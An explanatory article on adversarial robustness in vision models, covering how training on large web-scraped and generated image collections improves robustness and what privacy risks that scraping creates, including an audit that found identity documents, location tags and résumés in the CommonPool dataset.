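# Personal data in the web-scraped image collections used to train robust vision models

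## Why robust vision models use unlabeled web images, and where privacy comes in

A vision model is a program that takes in an image and outputs information about it, such as the name of the object shown. Engineers train one by running many example images through a neural network and adjusting its weights, the network's internal numbers, until its outputs match the correct ones. A robust vision model must stay accurate even when someone has tampered with the image or when the image looks unlike anything in the training set. Training for robustness takes far more images than training for ordinary accuracy. Engineers usually get these images from the web, where they are unlabeled and many show people who were never asked for consent.

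### Adversarial examples and how to train against them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known demonstration, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), uses a photograph of a panda. The image classifier GoogLeNet labeled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a very faint layer of computed noise was added, the same network labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. The radiology review *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the figure with these numbers.

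The noise looks random, but the attacker works out for each pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the model's error, then shifts the pixel that way by a tiny fixed amount. In the panda picture, that amount was about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect of such small changes mostly by the number of pixels. Suppose a single unit multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of *m*, and every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by ε*mn*. A photograph has so many pixels that this total can be large even when ε is tiny.

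Attackers can also alter physical objects. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes how researchers caused a sign classifier to misidentify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit, usually a maximum change per pixel. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives the strict definition, which counts an image as a failure if *any* altered version within the limit is misclassified. Because nobody can test every altered version, most published figures come from the strongest attacks available at the time, and a better attack can lower them. One model in that paper's comparison had a robust accuracy of 57.4% until an attack with a thousand restarts reduced it to 52.9% on a sample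 of the test images.

A model's accuracy on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to its accuracy under attack. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, on the standard ImageNet collection. It got 76.6% of the unaltered pictures right, but none when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Their own model, trained on more than a billion captioned web images to resist such attacks, got 60.0% right under the same attack.

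The method behind that result is adversarial training: training a model on adversarial examples made during training, so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

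Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and θ the model's weights. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation δ is the change to the image, *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, and 𝔼 is an average over images. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change that increases the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep the average loss low even when every image is changed in this way.

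In practice, training alternates between altering the images and adjusting the network's weights. The program takes a batch of images and changes each one in several small steps that raise the loss, pulling the image back whenever a step exceeds the limit. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images and starts again with new attacks, because the earlier ones were tailored to the previous weights. Training with random noise instead is much less effective. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, while adversarial training cut the error from 89.4% to 17.9%.

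Wang and colleagues put the extra computing for this method at five to ten times that of ordinary training, and NIST notes that the resulting models usually do somewhat worse on clean images. The method also did not solve the problem right away. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the model that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack.

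"Robust" also has a broader sense, which covers changes that no attacker designed, such as blur from a shaking camera or a pencil sketch shown to a model trained on photographs. Researchers test for this kind of robustness by measuring plain accuracy on separate collections, such as ImageNet-Sketch. Resistance to attacks carries over only partly to these changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training of an existing network helped it with structural variations in pictures but not with changes in colour.

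### Learning from pictures that nobody has labelled

Labelling is the bottleneck, since a person has to look at every picture and write down what is in it. Carmon and colleagues observed that much of what a robust model must learn does not depend on the label. For example, an invisible change to the pixels of a photograph does not change which animal it shows, even if nobody has recorded which animal that is. A trainer can therefore penalise the model for answering differently on the original and the altered copy without knowing the right answer.

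Their training loss shows this directly. It has two parts:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = L_{\text{standard}}(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{x'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

The part after the plus sign doesn't use the label *y*. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer for the original image *x* with those for the worst permitted altered version *x′*. The number β sets how much this comparison counts.

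Stability alone is not enough, because a model that answers "cat" to every image is perfectly stable. The standard part of the loss rules out such a model, but it needs a label for each image. For unlabeled images, the trainer uses pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model, rather than a person, assigns. The trainer first fits an ordinary classifier to the available labeled images, then runs it on the unlabeled ones and records its answers. Finally, the trainer fits the robust model to both sets. An ordinary classifier is good enough for this because it only has to label unaltered images, which it does well. With half a million extra images, Carmon and colleagues improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than five points over the best earlier results.

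Pseudo-labels are sometimes wrong, which can harm training. According to *Towards Robust Pseudo-Label Learning in Semantic Segmentation* (2025), the usual precaution is to keep only those to which the labeling model assigns high confidence.

CLIP-type models instead learn to match pictures with captions, using the text that websites attached to the pictures in place of labels. Nobody has checked that this text is correct. Wang and colleagues used an equal mix of web captions and machine-written captions, which serve much the same purpose as pseudo-labels.

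By either route, a picture can go from a website into a training run without anyone looking at it. This saves labor but creates a privacy risk, because a person labeling images by hand might have noticed a passport. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports finding passport numbers in CommonPool, a public pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that researchers scraped from the web.

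### One photograph, from upload to model

Suppose a photographer takes a portrait of a wedding guest, Maria, and the photographer's studio posts it on its website. In Hong and colleagues' terms, Maria is the data subject, the photographer is the data owner, the studio is the data uploader, and whoever runs the website is the site host. Maria may not know that the picture is online.

Some time later Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, saves a copy of the page. In Hong and colleagues' scheme, Common Crawl is the web archiver. Its archives are far too messy to train on, so a dataset curator has to turn them into a dataset. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) did this for CommonPool in *DataComp*. They went through every Common Crawl snapshot from 2014 to 2022 and extracted the addresses of images together with their alt text, the short descriptions that websites attach to pictures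 for accessibility. This gave them about 88 billion pairs. They tried to download some 40 billion of the images and got 16.8 billion. After discarding unsafe material and near-copies of their test images, they had about 13.1 billion left, from which they drew 12.8 billion at random.

At this point, Maria's portrait loses its link to the web page where it appeared. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the extraction keeps the address of the image file but not the address of the page. The file is often on the server of a content delivery company unconnected to the studio, so someone who reads the list may have no practical way to tell whose picture it is or what terms the studio had set for its use.

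The curators then released a table of addresses, captions and technical details, without the images. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, distributes the table. Anyone who wants to train on CommonPool (the dataset user) runs a script that fetches each image from its address, so every user scrapes the web again. Users don't all get the same images. When Lee and colleagues tried the smallest version of the pool, they could reach 9.8 million of its 12.8 million images, and an address that still works may now lead to a different picture. If the studio takes down Maria's portrait, later users will not get it from that address, but earlier users will still have their copies.

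Finally, the dataset user trains a model and may release it to model users. The model contains no image files, so the portrait remains only through its effect on the weights, which may be negligible or may be enough to reveal some information.

### Two separate risks

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". A photograph of a recognisable person qualifies even without a caption naming them, so Maria's portrait is personal data.

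Memorization is a model's retention of details specific to individual training examples. A classifier has memorized something about Maria if it reacts to her exact portrait in a way it would not have without training on it, but not if it has only learned what wedding guests tend to look like. The clearest cases come from image generators. Hong and colleagues cite work in which researchers prompted Stable Diffusion and Imagen with captions from the training data and got back pictures almost identical to the originals. Memorization is harder to see in a classifier, which outputs labels instead of pictures, but it is still possible.

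Collection risk is the harm from gathering, copying and reusing personal data, whether or not a model reveals it. Leakage risk is the harm from a trained model revealing who or what was in its training data. One can occur without the other, though people often confuse them.

Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier scraped dataset much like CommonPool, and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the hosting website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images". That was accurate, but the dataset's list of links still pointed every downloader to the records. The harm came from the collection itself and would have been the same if nobody had ever trained a model on the records.

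A model can leak personal data even when the data was collected properly. For example, a clinic might train a skin-cancer classifier on photographs its patients freely contributed for that purpose. An outsider who already has a photograph of one patient's skin might be able to work out from the model's responses that the photograph was in the training set, which is called membership inference. The outsider would then know that the patient had been to the clinic.

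A developer who shows that a model leaks nothing has therefore answered only half of the complaint, because Maria's portrait still went to an unknown number of strangers for a purpose she had never heard of.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy explains why the standard defense of scraping, that the pictures were already public, does not settle whether it respects privacy. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) introduced the theory, and *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) restated it. On her account, privacy depends on whether information flows in the way that its original setting leads people to expect. Those expectations cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Patients accept that their doctor may pass their records to a specialist, but they would be dismayed to learn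 that the doctor had sold them to a marketing company. Similarly, a guest who is content for friends to look through a wedding album online has not agreed to appear in a training set.

Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) that judges applying the theory would have to compare each new technology with an older setting, and that large companies would be better than individuals at arguing for a comparison that favors them. This is a serious concern about putting the theory into law, but it does not show that a picture is free for any use once it is online.

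## Deciding how many scraped images a robustness target needs

Every picture of a person in a training set adds to collection risk, so whoever builds the set should find out how many pictures the robustness target requires. No formula gives that number for real photographs, but a simplified mathematical model explains why robustness requires more data than ordinary accuracy. Experiments, most of them since 2019, also show how much a given number of extra images has improved robust accuracy.

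The shortage of data is easy to see in ordinary adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy on attacked test images. On attacked training images it scored nearly 100%, as Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) point out in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* Much of the resistance the network learned on its training images did not carry over to new ones.

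### Why robustness takes more examples

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues studied the shortage with a toy model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), and Carmon and colleagues extended the analysis to unlabeled data. An "image" in this model is a list of *d* numbers, which stand in for pixels. There are two equally common classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and both come from one fixed pattern μ:

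$$x = y\mu + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

An image of class +1 is the pattern plus random noise *z*, and an image of class −1 is the pattern with its signs reversed, plus noise. The pattern's values have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of σ = (*n*₀*d*)^{1/4}. About *n*₀ labeled examples are enough to build a usable ordinary classifier, so a larger *n*₀ means a harder task.

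To build a classifier, the trainer multiplies each example by its label and averages the results into a single list of numbers, θ. The noise partly cancels because it differs from example to example, while the pattern stays. The classifier multiplies a new image by θ pixel by pixel, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the total.

Now let an attacker shift each pixel by up to ε. As in the panda picture, tiny shifts add up over many pixels. Carmon and colleagues show that the error rate under attack is at most

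$$Q\left(\frac{\mu\cdot\theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|} - \frac{\epsilon\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *Q*(*t*) is the chance that a standard normal random number exceeds *t*. The error shrinks as the value in the brackets grows. The fraction on the left measures how closely θ matches the true pattern, given the noise. The one on the right is the most the attacker can subtract. With no attacker it drops out, and the formula gives the ordinary error.

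With *n*₀ = 10, *d* = 100,000 and ε = 0.4, the noise has a standard deviation of about 32 per pixel, so a pattern value of about 1 is too small to detect in any single pixel. For 10 labeled examples, the left-hand fraction is about 1, which gives an ordinary error of 16%. The attacker can subtract up to 4 from this, enough to make the classifier fail on nearly every image.

Resisting the attack takes a θ much closer to the true pattern, and so more examples to average over. Carmon and colleagues give a number that is enough:

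$$n \ge n_0 \cdot 4\epsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_0}} = 10 \times 4 \times 0.16 \times 100 = 640$$

With 640 examples, the left-hand fraction rises to about 6.2, and the error under attack falls to roughly 1% at most. The theorem behind the formula guarantees an error below 0.1%, but only when *d* is large enough compared with *n*₀. These values are too small for that guarantee to apply, and the general bound in the proof gives about 5%.

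The formula also does not show that 640 examples are necessary. Schmidt and colleagues proved that any method needs a minimum number of examples to do noticeably better than a coin toss under attack. Carmon and colleagues restate that minimum as *n*₀ε²√(*d*/*n*₀)/(8 log *d*), which is less than 2 here. This minimum exceeds the 10 examples needed for ordinary accuracy only when images have several million pixels, and the gap keeps widening as images get larger.

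Most of the extra examples don't need labels. The trainer builds a rough classifier from the 10 labeled images, uses it to assign pseudo-labels to unlabeled ones, and averages again. For this procedure, the proof replaces the factor 4 with 288, which raises the number of images from 640 to about 46,000. Much of that increase comes from the proof allowing for pseudo-labels that are right only 58% of the time. The rough classifier in this example is right about 84% of the time, and using that figure gives about 1,400 unlabeled images. Uesato and colleagues independently proved a similar result in which a single labeled example is enough to start from.

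So far every unlabeled image has belonged to one of the two classes. A scraped pool is never that clean. Suppose only a share α of it is relevant and the rest is pure noise. The sufficient number becomes

$$\tilde{n} \ge n_0 \cdot \frac{288\,\epsilon^2}{\alpha^2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_0}}$$

If only one image in ten is relevant, the total needed rises from 46,000 to 4.6 million, of which 460,000 are relevant. In general, when a share α of the images is relevant, the number of relevant images needed grows by a factor of 1/α and the total by 1/α². This is because irrelevant images receive pseudo-labels too, which reduces the pattern in the average to a share α of its former strength, while the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of images. Carmon and colleagues also proved that this kind of self-training needs at least this many images, apart from a constant factor. A badly targeted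 pool is therefore worse for privacy as well, since reaching the same result takes more pictures, both relevant and irrelevant.

None of these numbers belongs in a data plan for real photographs. Nobody can look up *n*₀ for a collection of wedding pictures, and a real class is far more varied than one pattern under random noise. In the toy model, any ordinary classifier that is accurate enough is also robust, which is not true for real images. When Carmon and colleagues trained a real network on extra images without adversarial training, it got 96.4% of clean test images right and none of the attacked ones. They also cite other theoretical settings where the obstacle is computing power or a conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy, and where more images would not obviously help. The toy model still offers two predictions to test on real pictures, that unlabeled examples can provide most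 of the data needed for robustness and that irrelevant ones greatly increase the number of images required.

### Robust self-training, step by step

Carmon and colleagues tested both predictions on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 labeled training images. They called their method robust self-training, and it ran as follows:

1. Pick relevant images from a large pool. The pool was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79.3 million small pictures, since withdrawn, that its makers had gathered by sending keywords to image search engines. Most of them show nothing from CIFAR-10's ten classes. The team trained a classifier with eleven possible answers, the ten classes plus "none of these", and removed near-copies of the CIFAR-10 test images. For each class they kept the 50,000 pictures that the classifier assigned to it most confidently, 500,000 in all.
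2. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images and use it to pseudo-label the other 500,000. Theirs was 96.0% accurate on clean test images.
3. Train the robust model on both sets together. Half of each batch came from the labeled images, so a labeled image counted ten times as much as a pseudo-labeled one. The program attacked every image in ten small steps, within a limit of 8 out of 255 per colour value.

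The final step took 28 hours on four graphics processors. Robust accuracy rose to 62.5%, from 55.4% for TRADES, the leading method without extra data. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Robust accuracy falls to 59.53% under the stronger set of attacks that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs on every model. The result was a record in 2019 but is now well behind the leaders.

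The same 500,000 pictures improved an ordinary classifier by only 0.4 points. That contrast is better evidence than the toy model is that a shortage of data limits robustness more than ordinary accuracy.

Labels made little difference. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, adding 531,000 unlabeled images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, compared with 86.4% when the same images had their true labels. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with extra images but only 8,000 of the 50,000 labels matched the best model trained with all the labels and no extra images.

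Irrelevant images did less harm than the toy model predicts. Adversarial training still improved noticeably when only half of the extra images were relevant, and at 80% it did about as well as when all of them came from the "relevant" set. Completely irrelevant images brought almost no gain. Even in the "relevant" set, many of the supposed frog and deer images showed something else.

Altering the existing images was not a substitute for adding new ones. Carmon and colleagues tried two popular ways of altering the labeled images, one of which blanks out random squares. The better one reached 51.2%, lower than TRADES reached without either.

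Uesato and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion. With 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy was 32.5%. Adding the rest of their training images without labels raised it to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when all the images were labeled. Also using Tiny Images raised the best result on the full CIFAR-10 task from 52.58% to 56.30%. Those last two figures come from a stronger attack than the one behind Carmon and colleagues' 62.5%. Under an attack that both teams used, their best models scored within about a percentage point of each other.

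Both papers argued for unlabeled data because it costs less. Uesato and colleagues contrasted hiring people to label images with "scraping images off the web", which is far cheaper. That comparison does not account for any harm to the people pictured.

### Training on a billion web images

Tiny Images could not supply much more than half a million pictures relevant to CIFAR-10. Later projects used far larger pools and models that learn from captions. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) introduced AdvXL, a method for adversarially training very large models on web-scale data. Cihang Xie of UC Santa Cruz worked on both AdvXL and ΔCLIP, the robust CLIP-type model from *Double Visual Defense*.

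Wang and colleagues trained ΔCLIP on DataComp-1B, which contains about 1.4 billion image-text pairs filtered from the 12.8 billion in CommonPool. CommonPool's curators therefore scraped roughly nine pairs for each one kept in DataComp-1B. Training ran in three stages to save computing, and the number of attack steps increased with each stage. The first stage used 5.12 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels, so it used each image several times on average. The second used 512 million samples at 224 by 224, and the third used 128 million at 336 by 336. The whole run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

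ΔCLIP reached 60.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier model in Wang and colleagues' table. The difference was often greater on other collections. Under the same attack, ΔCLIP recognised 88.0% of the pictures in a collection of car models, compared with 12.7% for the best earlier model. On satellite images it did worse than the best earlier model, with 5.0% against 11.1%.

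The 17.5-point lead on ImageNet does not isolate the value of a billion images, because the models differed in too many other ways. ΔCLIP is a larger network, works at a higher resolution, and trained on attacked images from the start. The earlier models were ordinary CLIP networks that had learned from 400 million web pictures and then got a short round of adversarial training on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues suspect that this short round made the earlier models fit ImageNet too closely, which would explain why they do so poorly on cars. A fair test of volume would train the same network in the same way on smaller and smaller shares of DataComp-1B.

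### Volume against curation

Zimmerli and colleagues looked for the effect of data volume by comparing 36 finished models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the images are altered. On average, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in this rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point drop.

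Large models are usually trained on large datasets, so each of these figures includes some of the other factor's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the drop in attack success rate for ten times more data shrank to 0.46 points, while the drop for a model ten times larger stayed at 12.53. By that estimate, going from a million images to a billion would lower the attack success rate by less than one and a half points. They point out that the separate figures are still useful because nobody trains a huge model on a tiny dataset.

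Curation seems to explain some of the differences in robustness that dataset size does not. DINOv2, a family of models from Meta that learns from pictures without labels or captions, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3% for its largest version. It trained on 142 million curated images. The best SigLIP models, which learn from web captions, came close but trained on about 155 times as many images. CLIP models mostly did worse than the size of their datasets would predict, and Zimmerli and colleagues blame the quality of web captions and pictures. Even so, a given CLIP network was nearly always more robust when it had trained on a larger dataset.

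Zimmerli and colleagues tested the models on images altered with coloured masks, pasted objects, blur, artistic styles and similar changes, but not on attacks computed from the model's own gradients, which adversarial training is mainly meant to counter. Most comparisons among the 36 models also mix differences in data with differences in design, size or training method, although some of the CLIP networks share a design and differ mainly in their data. The study is good evidence against assuming that ten times as many images will make a model much more robust to unusual images, but it doesn't show how many images adversarial training needs.

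In an older comparison, training on web pictures appeared to help a lot with unusual inputs. ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. A network trained on ImageNet got 10.2% of them right. The largest of Facebook's networks trained on Instagram pictures got 61.0%, according to *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019). Here too, the better model was also bigger.

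### Training on a well-chosen fraction

If a model learns much more from some images than from others, a trainer could keep the more useful ones and drop the rest. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) describe a way to do this in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*. They look for images near the decision boundary, which is where the predicted class changes in the model's internal representation of the data. An attacker can move such an image across the boundary with only a small change.

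Attacking every image to find these ones would take too long. Ghosh and colleagues instead use the ordinary classifier that robust self-training already needs. Its second-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers summarising the content, and *k*-means sorts these lists into clusters. The program then measures each image's distance to the closest cluster centre, *d*₁, and to the next closest, *d*₂. It keeps the images with the smallest values of |*d*₁ − *d*₂|, because a small value means that the image lies between two clusters.

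Keeping only boundary images would make the model fit the boundary too closely, so the program mixes in images from farther away. The best mix on CIFAR-10, using a fifth of a generated pool, was 40% boundary images and 60% others.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for one network design. "Stepwise attack" is the repeated small-step attack that adversarial training uses, and AutoAttack is the stronger set of attacks that RobustBench runs.

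| Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, stepwise attack | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 55.4% | 49.2% |
| 500,000 scraped | 89.7% | 62.5% | 58.6% |
| 100,000 scraped, chosen near the boundary | 88.7% | 60.7% | 57.8% |
| 100,000 scraped, chosen at random | 87.1% | 57.5% | 54.2% |
| 50,000 scraped, chosen near the boundary | 87.2% | 58.2% | 55.3% |
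| 50,000 scraped, chosen at random | 85.2% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
| 1 million generated | 85.7% | 61.8% | 58.4% |
| 200,000 generated, chosen near the boundary | 85.5% | 60.2% | 57.2% |

Ghosh and colleagues say they reached nearly the same robustness with five to ten times less extra data. On house numbers, this holds even for the tenfold cut, with which they got 86.3%, against 86.0% with all the extra images. On CIFAR-10, it depends on what counts as "nearly". Under the stepwise attack, a fivefold cut lowers robustness by 1.8 points and a tenfold cut lowers it by 4.3, more than half of what the extra images had gained. The choice of images matters, since a random fifth does worse than a well-chosen tenth. Training time fell by about half, from 28.5 hours to 14.8.

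The method was also tested on chest X-rays, which all come from patients. The labeled set had 852 images and the unlabeled set had 5,910. With all the unlabeled training images, robust accuracy peaked at 58%. With a tenth of them, chosen near the boundary, it reached 56%, and with a random tenth, 53%. A hospital might well accept losing two percentage points of accuracy to train on far fewer patients' scans.

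Training on fewer images does little for most of the people in a scraped dataset, because the program can only tell whether a picture is near the boundary after someone has downloaded it and run it through the classifier. The 50,000 images in the smallest selection above came from a set of 500,000, which came from 79.3 million. CIFAR-10 has no class for people, but finding enough images for its ten classes meant collecting whatever the search engines returned, including pictures of people.

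Training on only a selected subset of the scraped images reduces leakage risk for the people left out, because a model cannot memorize a picture it never trained on. It also gives the dataset user a reason to delete the unused images soon after selection, although they have already been collected and copied by then.

### Generated images in place of scraped ones

Many of the strongest CIFAR-10 models get their extra data from an image generator, usually a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures in small steps, so it can produce a new picture from pure noise. The trainer then gives each generated picture a pseudo-label and proceeds as in robust self-training.

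The results in the table above are directly comparable because the network design and the attacks are the same. With a million generated images, the model did almost as well under AutoAttack as with 500,000 scraped ones, at 58.4% against 58.6%. On clean images, it did four points worse with the generated images.

Engineers can generate as many images as their computers allow, and the number they use has risen steeply. Sven Gowal and colleagues reached about 65% robust accuracy in 2021 with 100 million generated images, according to Ghosh and colleagues. Zekai Wang and colleagues (a different group from the makers of ΔCLIP) used better diffusion models in 2023, and *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% for their model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 73.71% with a larger network and 500 million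 training samples, mixing one real CIFAR-10 image with every seven generated ones. With generated images alone they got 71.7%, still above the 2023 record.

Progress on this benchmark then seems to have slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench under the usual attack limit, none more recent than 2024. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the best method there used a few hundred million generated images. Zimmerli and colleagues report that Bartoldson and colleagues found the score levels off near 90% even with more data, partly because some of the attacked images fool people too.

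Generating images mainly requires computing time. Ghosh and colleagues' generator made about 71 images a second on one high-end graphics processor, or a million in 3.9 hours and 100 million in 16 days. They reduced this time by adjusting the generator to produce boundary images directly, instead of selecting them from a large pool. With 200,000 of these images, they reached 60.3% under the stepwise attack, and generating and training together took 15.7 hours instead of 61.

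That makes it attractive for privacy, at least on CIFAR-10. Ghosh and colleagues' adjusted generator had trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so the extra images required no new scraping. But a generator can reproduce some of the pictures it trained on, so a generated image may still contain personal data. A generator that covers a much wider range of subjects also needs broader training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures scraped from the web, so a team that uses it to avoid scraping still relies on someone else's scraping. The results above all concern tiny pictures in ten classes, and they don't show how well generated images would replace DataComp-1B for a model like ΔCLIP.

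### Finding the number for a new task

A team with a new task has to measure for itself how robustness changes with the number of scraped images. Carmon and colleagues trained models on random subsets of their 500,000 images. Using 100,000 gave about half the robustness gain of using all 500,000. With 40,000, the model did worse than one trained with no extra images, probably because they had not adjusted the training settings for such a small set. They judged that the benefit levelled off at around 500,000 images for their network and computing budget, and expected that number to rise as both improved.

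The plateau did move up in models trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. A plateau therefore reflects the network as much as the data. Before a team concludes that it needs more images, it should check whether a larger network or better settings would improve robustness with the images it has. Bartoldson and colleagues used their scaling curves to choose the network size and the number of samples together. They beat the 2023 record by about a point with the same computing budget and a network less than a third as large.

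A team that sets the attack, the limit on pixel changes and the lowest acceptable score in advance can stop collecting images once its model reaches that score. These details need to be specific because robustness at a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is a different requirement from robustness at 4/255 on ImageNet, and a score under the stepwise attack can be several points higher than one under AutoAttack.

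A team can do much of this measuring before any large download. CommonPool is distributed as a list of image URLs, so the team can download a small random sample, check what share is relevant, and estimate how many images it would need to download in total. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny Images, the ratio was about 160 images collected for each one used. If the ratio for a new task is similar, the team would do better to look for a narrower source or try generated images before downloading millions of strangers' photographs and discarding most of them.

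## Auditing a scraped collection for personal data

A team that downloads a small random sample to check how many images are relevant can also use it to see what personal data the pool contains. CommonPool's curators warned in its documentation that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset", but this warning doesn't specify how much or what kind. Hong and colleagues answered both questions, at least in part, by auditing a thousandth of the pool. Others can use much the same procedure on any scraped dataset too large to inspect in full.

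### Searching a sample of CommonPool

Before releasing CommonPool's table of image addresses and captions, the curators ran a face detector and filtered for sexual and toxic content, but they didn't run a tool that looks for details such as email addresses or social security numbers. Personal data could therefore remain in any of the four places that Hong and colleagues searched: the caption, the picture, the web address and the metadata (information stored alongside a picture, such as the time it was taken).

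In April 2025, the auditors downloaded the smallest official version of CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 million of its 12.8 billion entries. They used the download script's default settings, so they got what an ordinary user would get.

Many personal details appear only as text inside an image, such as on a scanned form. To find them, the team needed optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts pictured text into searchable text. They tested four free programs on 100 random CommonPool images whose text they had transcribed by hand. The best, PaddleOCR, found 68% of the legible words, and the worst found 8%. Developers mostly build these programs for documents or handwriting, whereas web images include many screenshots and product labels.

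The team then ran the captions and the text extracted from the images through Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal information. It combines fixed patterns, such as the layout of a card number, with language software that picks out names. Presidio flagged names in the captions of 1.3 million entries and in the image text of 3.3 million. It also flagged possible government ID numbers in 4,100 captions and 2,800 images. Many of these were false alarms, because Presidio often mistakes random strings of digits for account or ID numbers. The team therefore used it only to shortlist entries, and added the results of simple keyword searches. They then checked the shortlisted entries by hand and counted only what they could confirm.

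The auditors looked up the category of each web address's site in a database run by Cloudflare, an internet company. They also checked when the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had first recorded an image. They took metadata from the Exif tags, which cameras and editing programs write into image files.

### Identity documents, children and locations

The manual checks confirmed images of credit cards, driver's licenses, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. The birth certificates are less alarming than they sound, since most belonged to celebrities and US states often make such documents public. A few images showed fake documents, with captions on how to generate or buy card numbers. But the team traced one social security number, on a military document, to a social media account under the same person's name. CommonPool's copy of the picture came from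 a different image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

Keyword searches also turned up children's passports and birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and medical condition. Such pictures often came from news articles and blogs, whose publishers may well have had the parents' permission for that one use.

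Searching for personal data by type of website was much less productive. Cloudflare's "Safe for Kids" category led to about 12,700 entries, mostly toys and cartoons. A third came from an image host for a radio-control hobby forum. The team also checked sites in certification programs under COPPA, the US children's privacy law. These supplied 315 entries, of which 14 showed a child's face and 14 contained a name.

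Location tags are harmful in a different way, because people often don't know their photographs carry them. About 102,000 images in the sample had one. The download script had garbled the contents, so the team extracted the tags again for a random 5,000 of these images and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. At that rate, about 29,000 images in the sample and 29 million in the whole pool reveal exactly where they were taken. Around 6% of the images with coordinates also had a full name in their tags. Names usually appear in the "Artist" and "CameraOwnerName" fields, so the person exposed is often the photographer.

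Hong and colleagues also searched for full names next to words for religion, race or sexual orientation. They confirmed 42 entries that gave a named person's religion, 81 that gave race or ethnicity and 22 that gave sexual orientation. Some of these concerned celebrities, or people such as rabbis whose religion is public, but others did not. One caption named a high school student at a queer event, who had given the photograph to a news site along with an interview. The student had agreed to appear in an article, so the caption's presence in the collection is a good example of what Nissenbaum means by information leaving the setting in which someone shared it.

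### Counting résumés and scaling up

The audit's most careful count is of résumés. Hong and colleagues searched the text in the images for "resume", "curriculum vitae", "cv" and "cover letter", excluding anything with filler such as "sample text", which gave them 3,634 downloaded images. They inspected each one and removed those that were illegible, obviously fake or not résumés, which left 805. They then searched online for the people named and counted 168 résumés as belonging to real people. Each of these matched a LinkedIn profile, Facebook page or news article on at least three details, such as middle name, job title and graduation year.

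Of these, 112 gave a physical address. Some also included a photograph, a date of birth, a religion, a disability, a criminal record or a passport number. People had put other people's information in them too, such as the phone numbers of referees and the birth dates of their own children.

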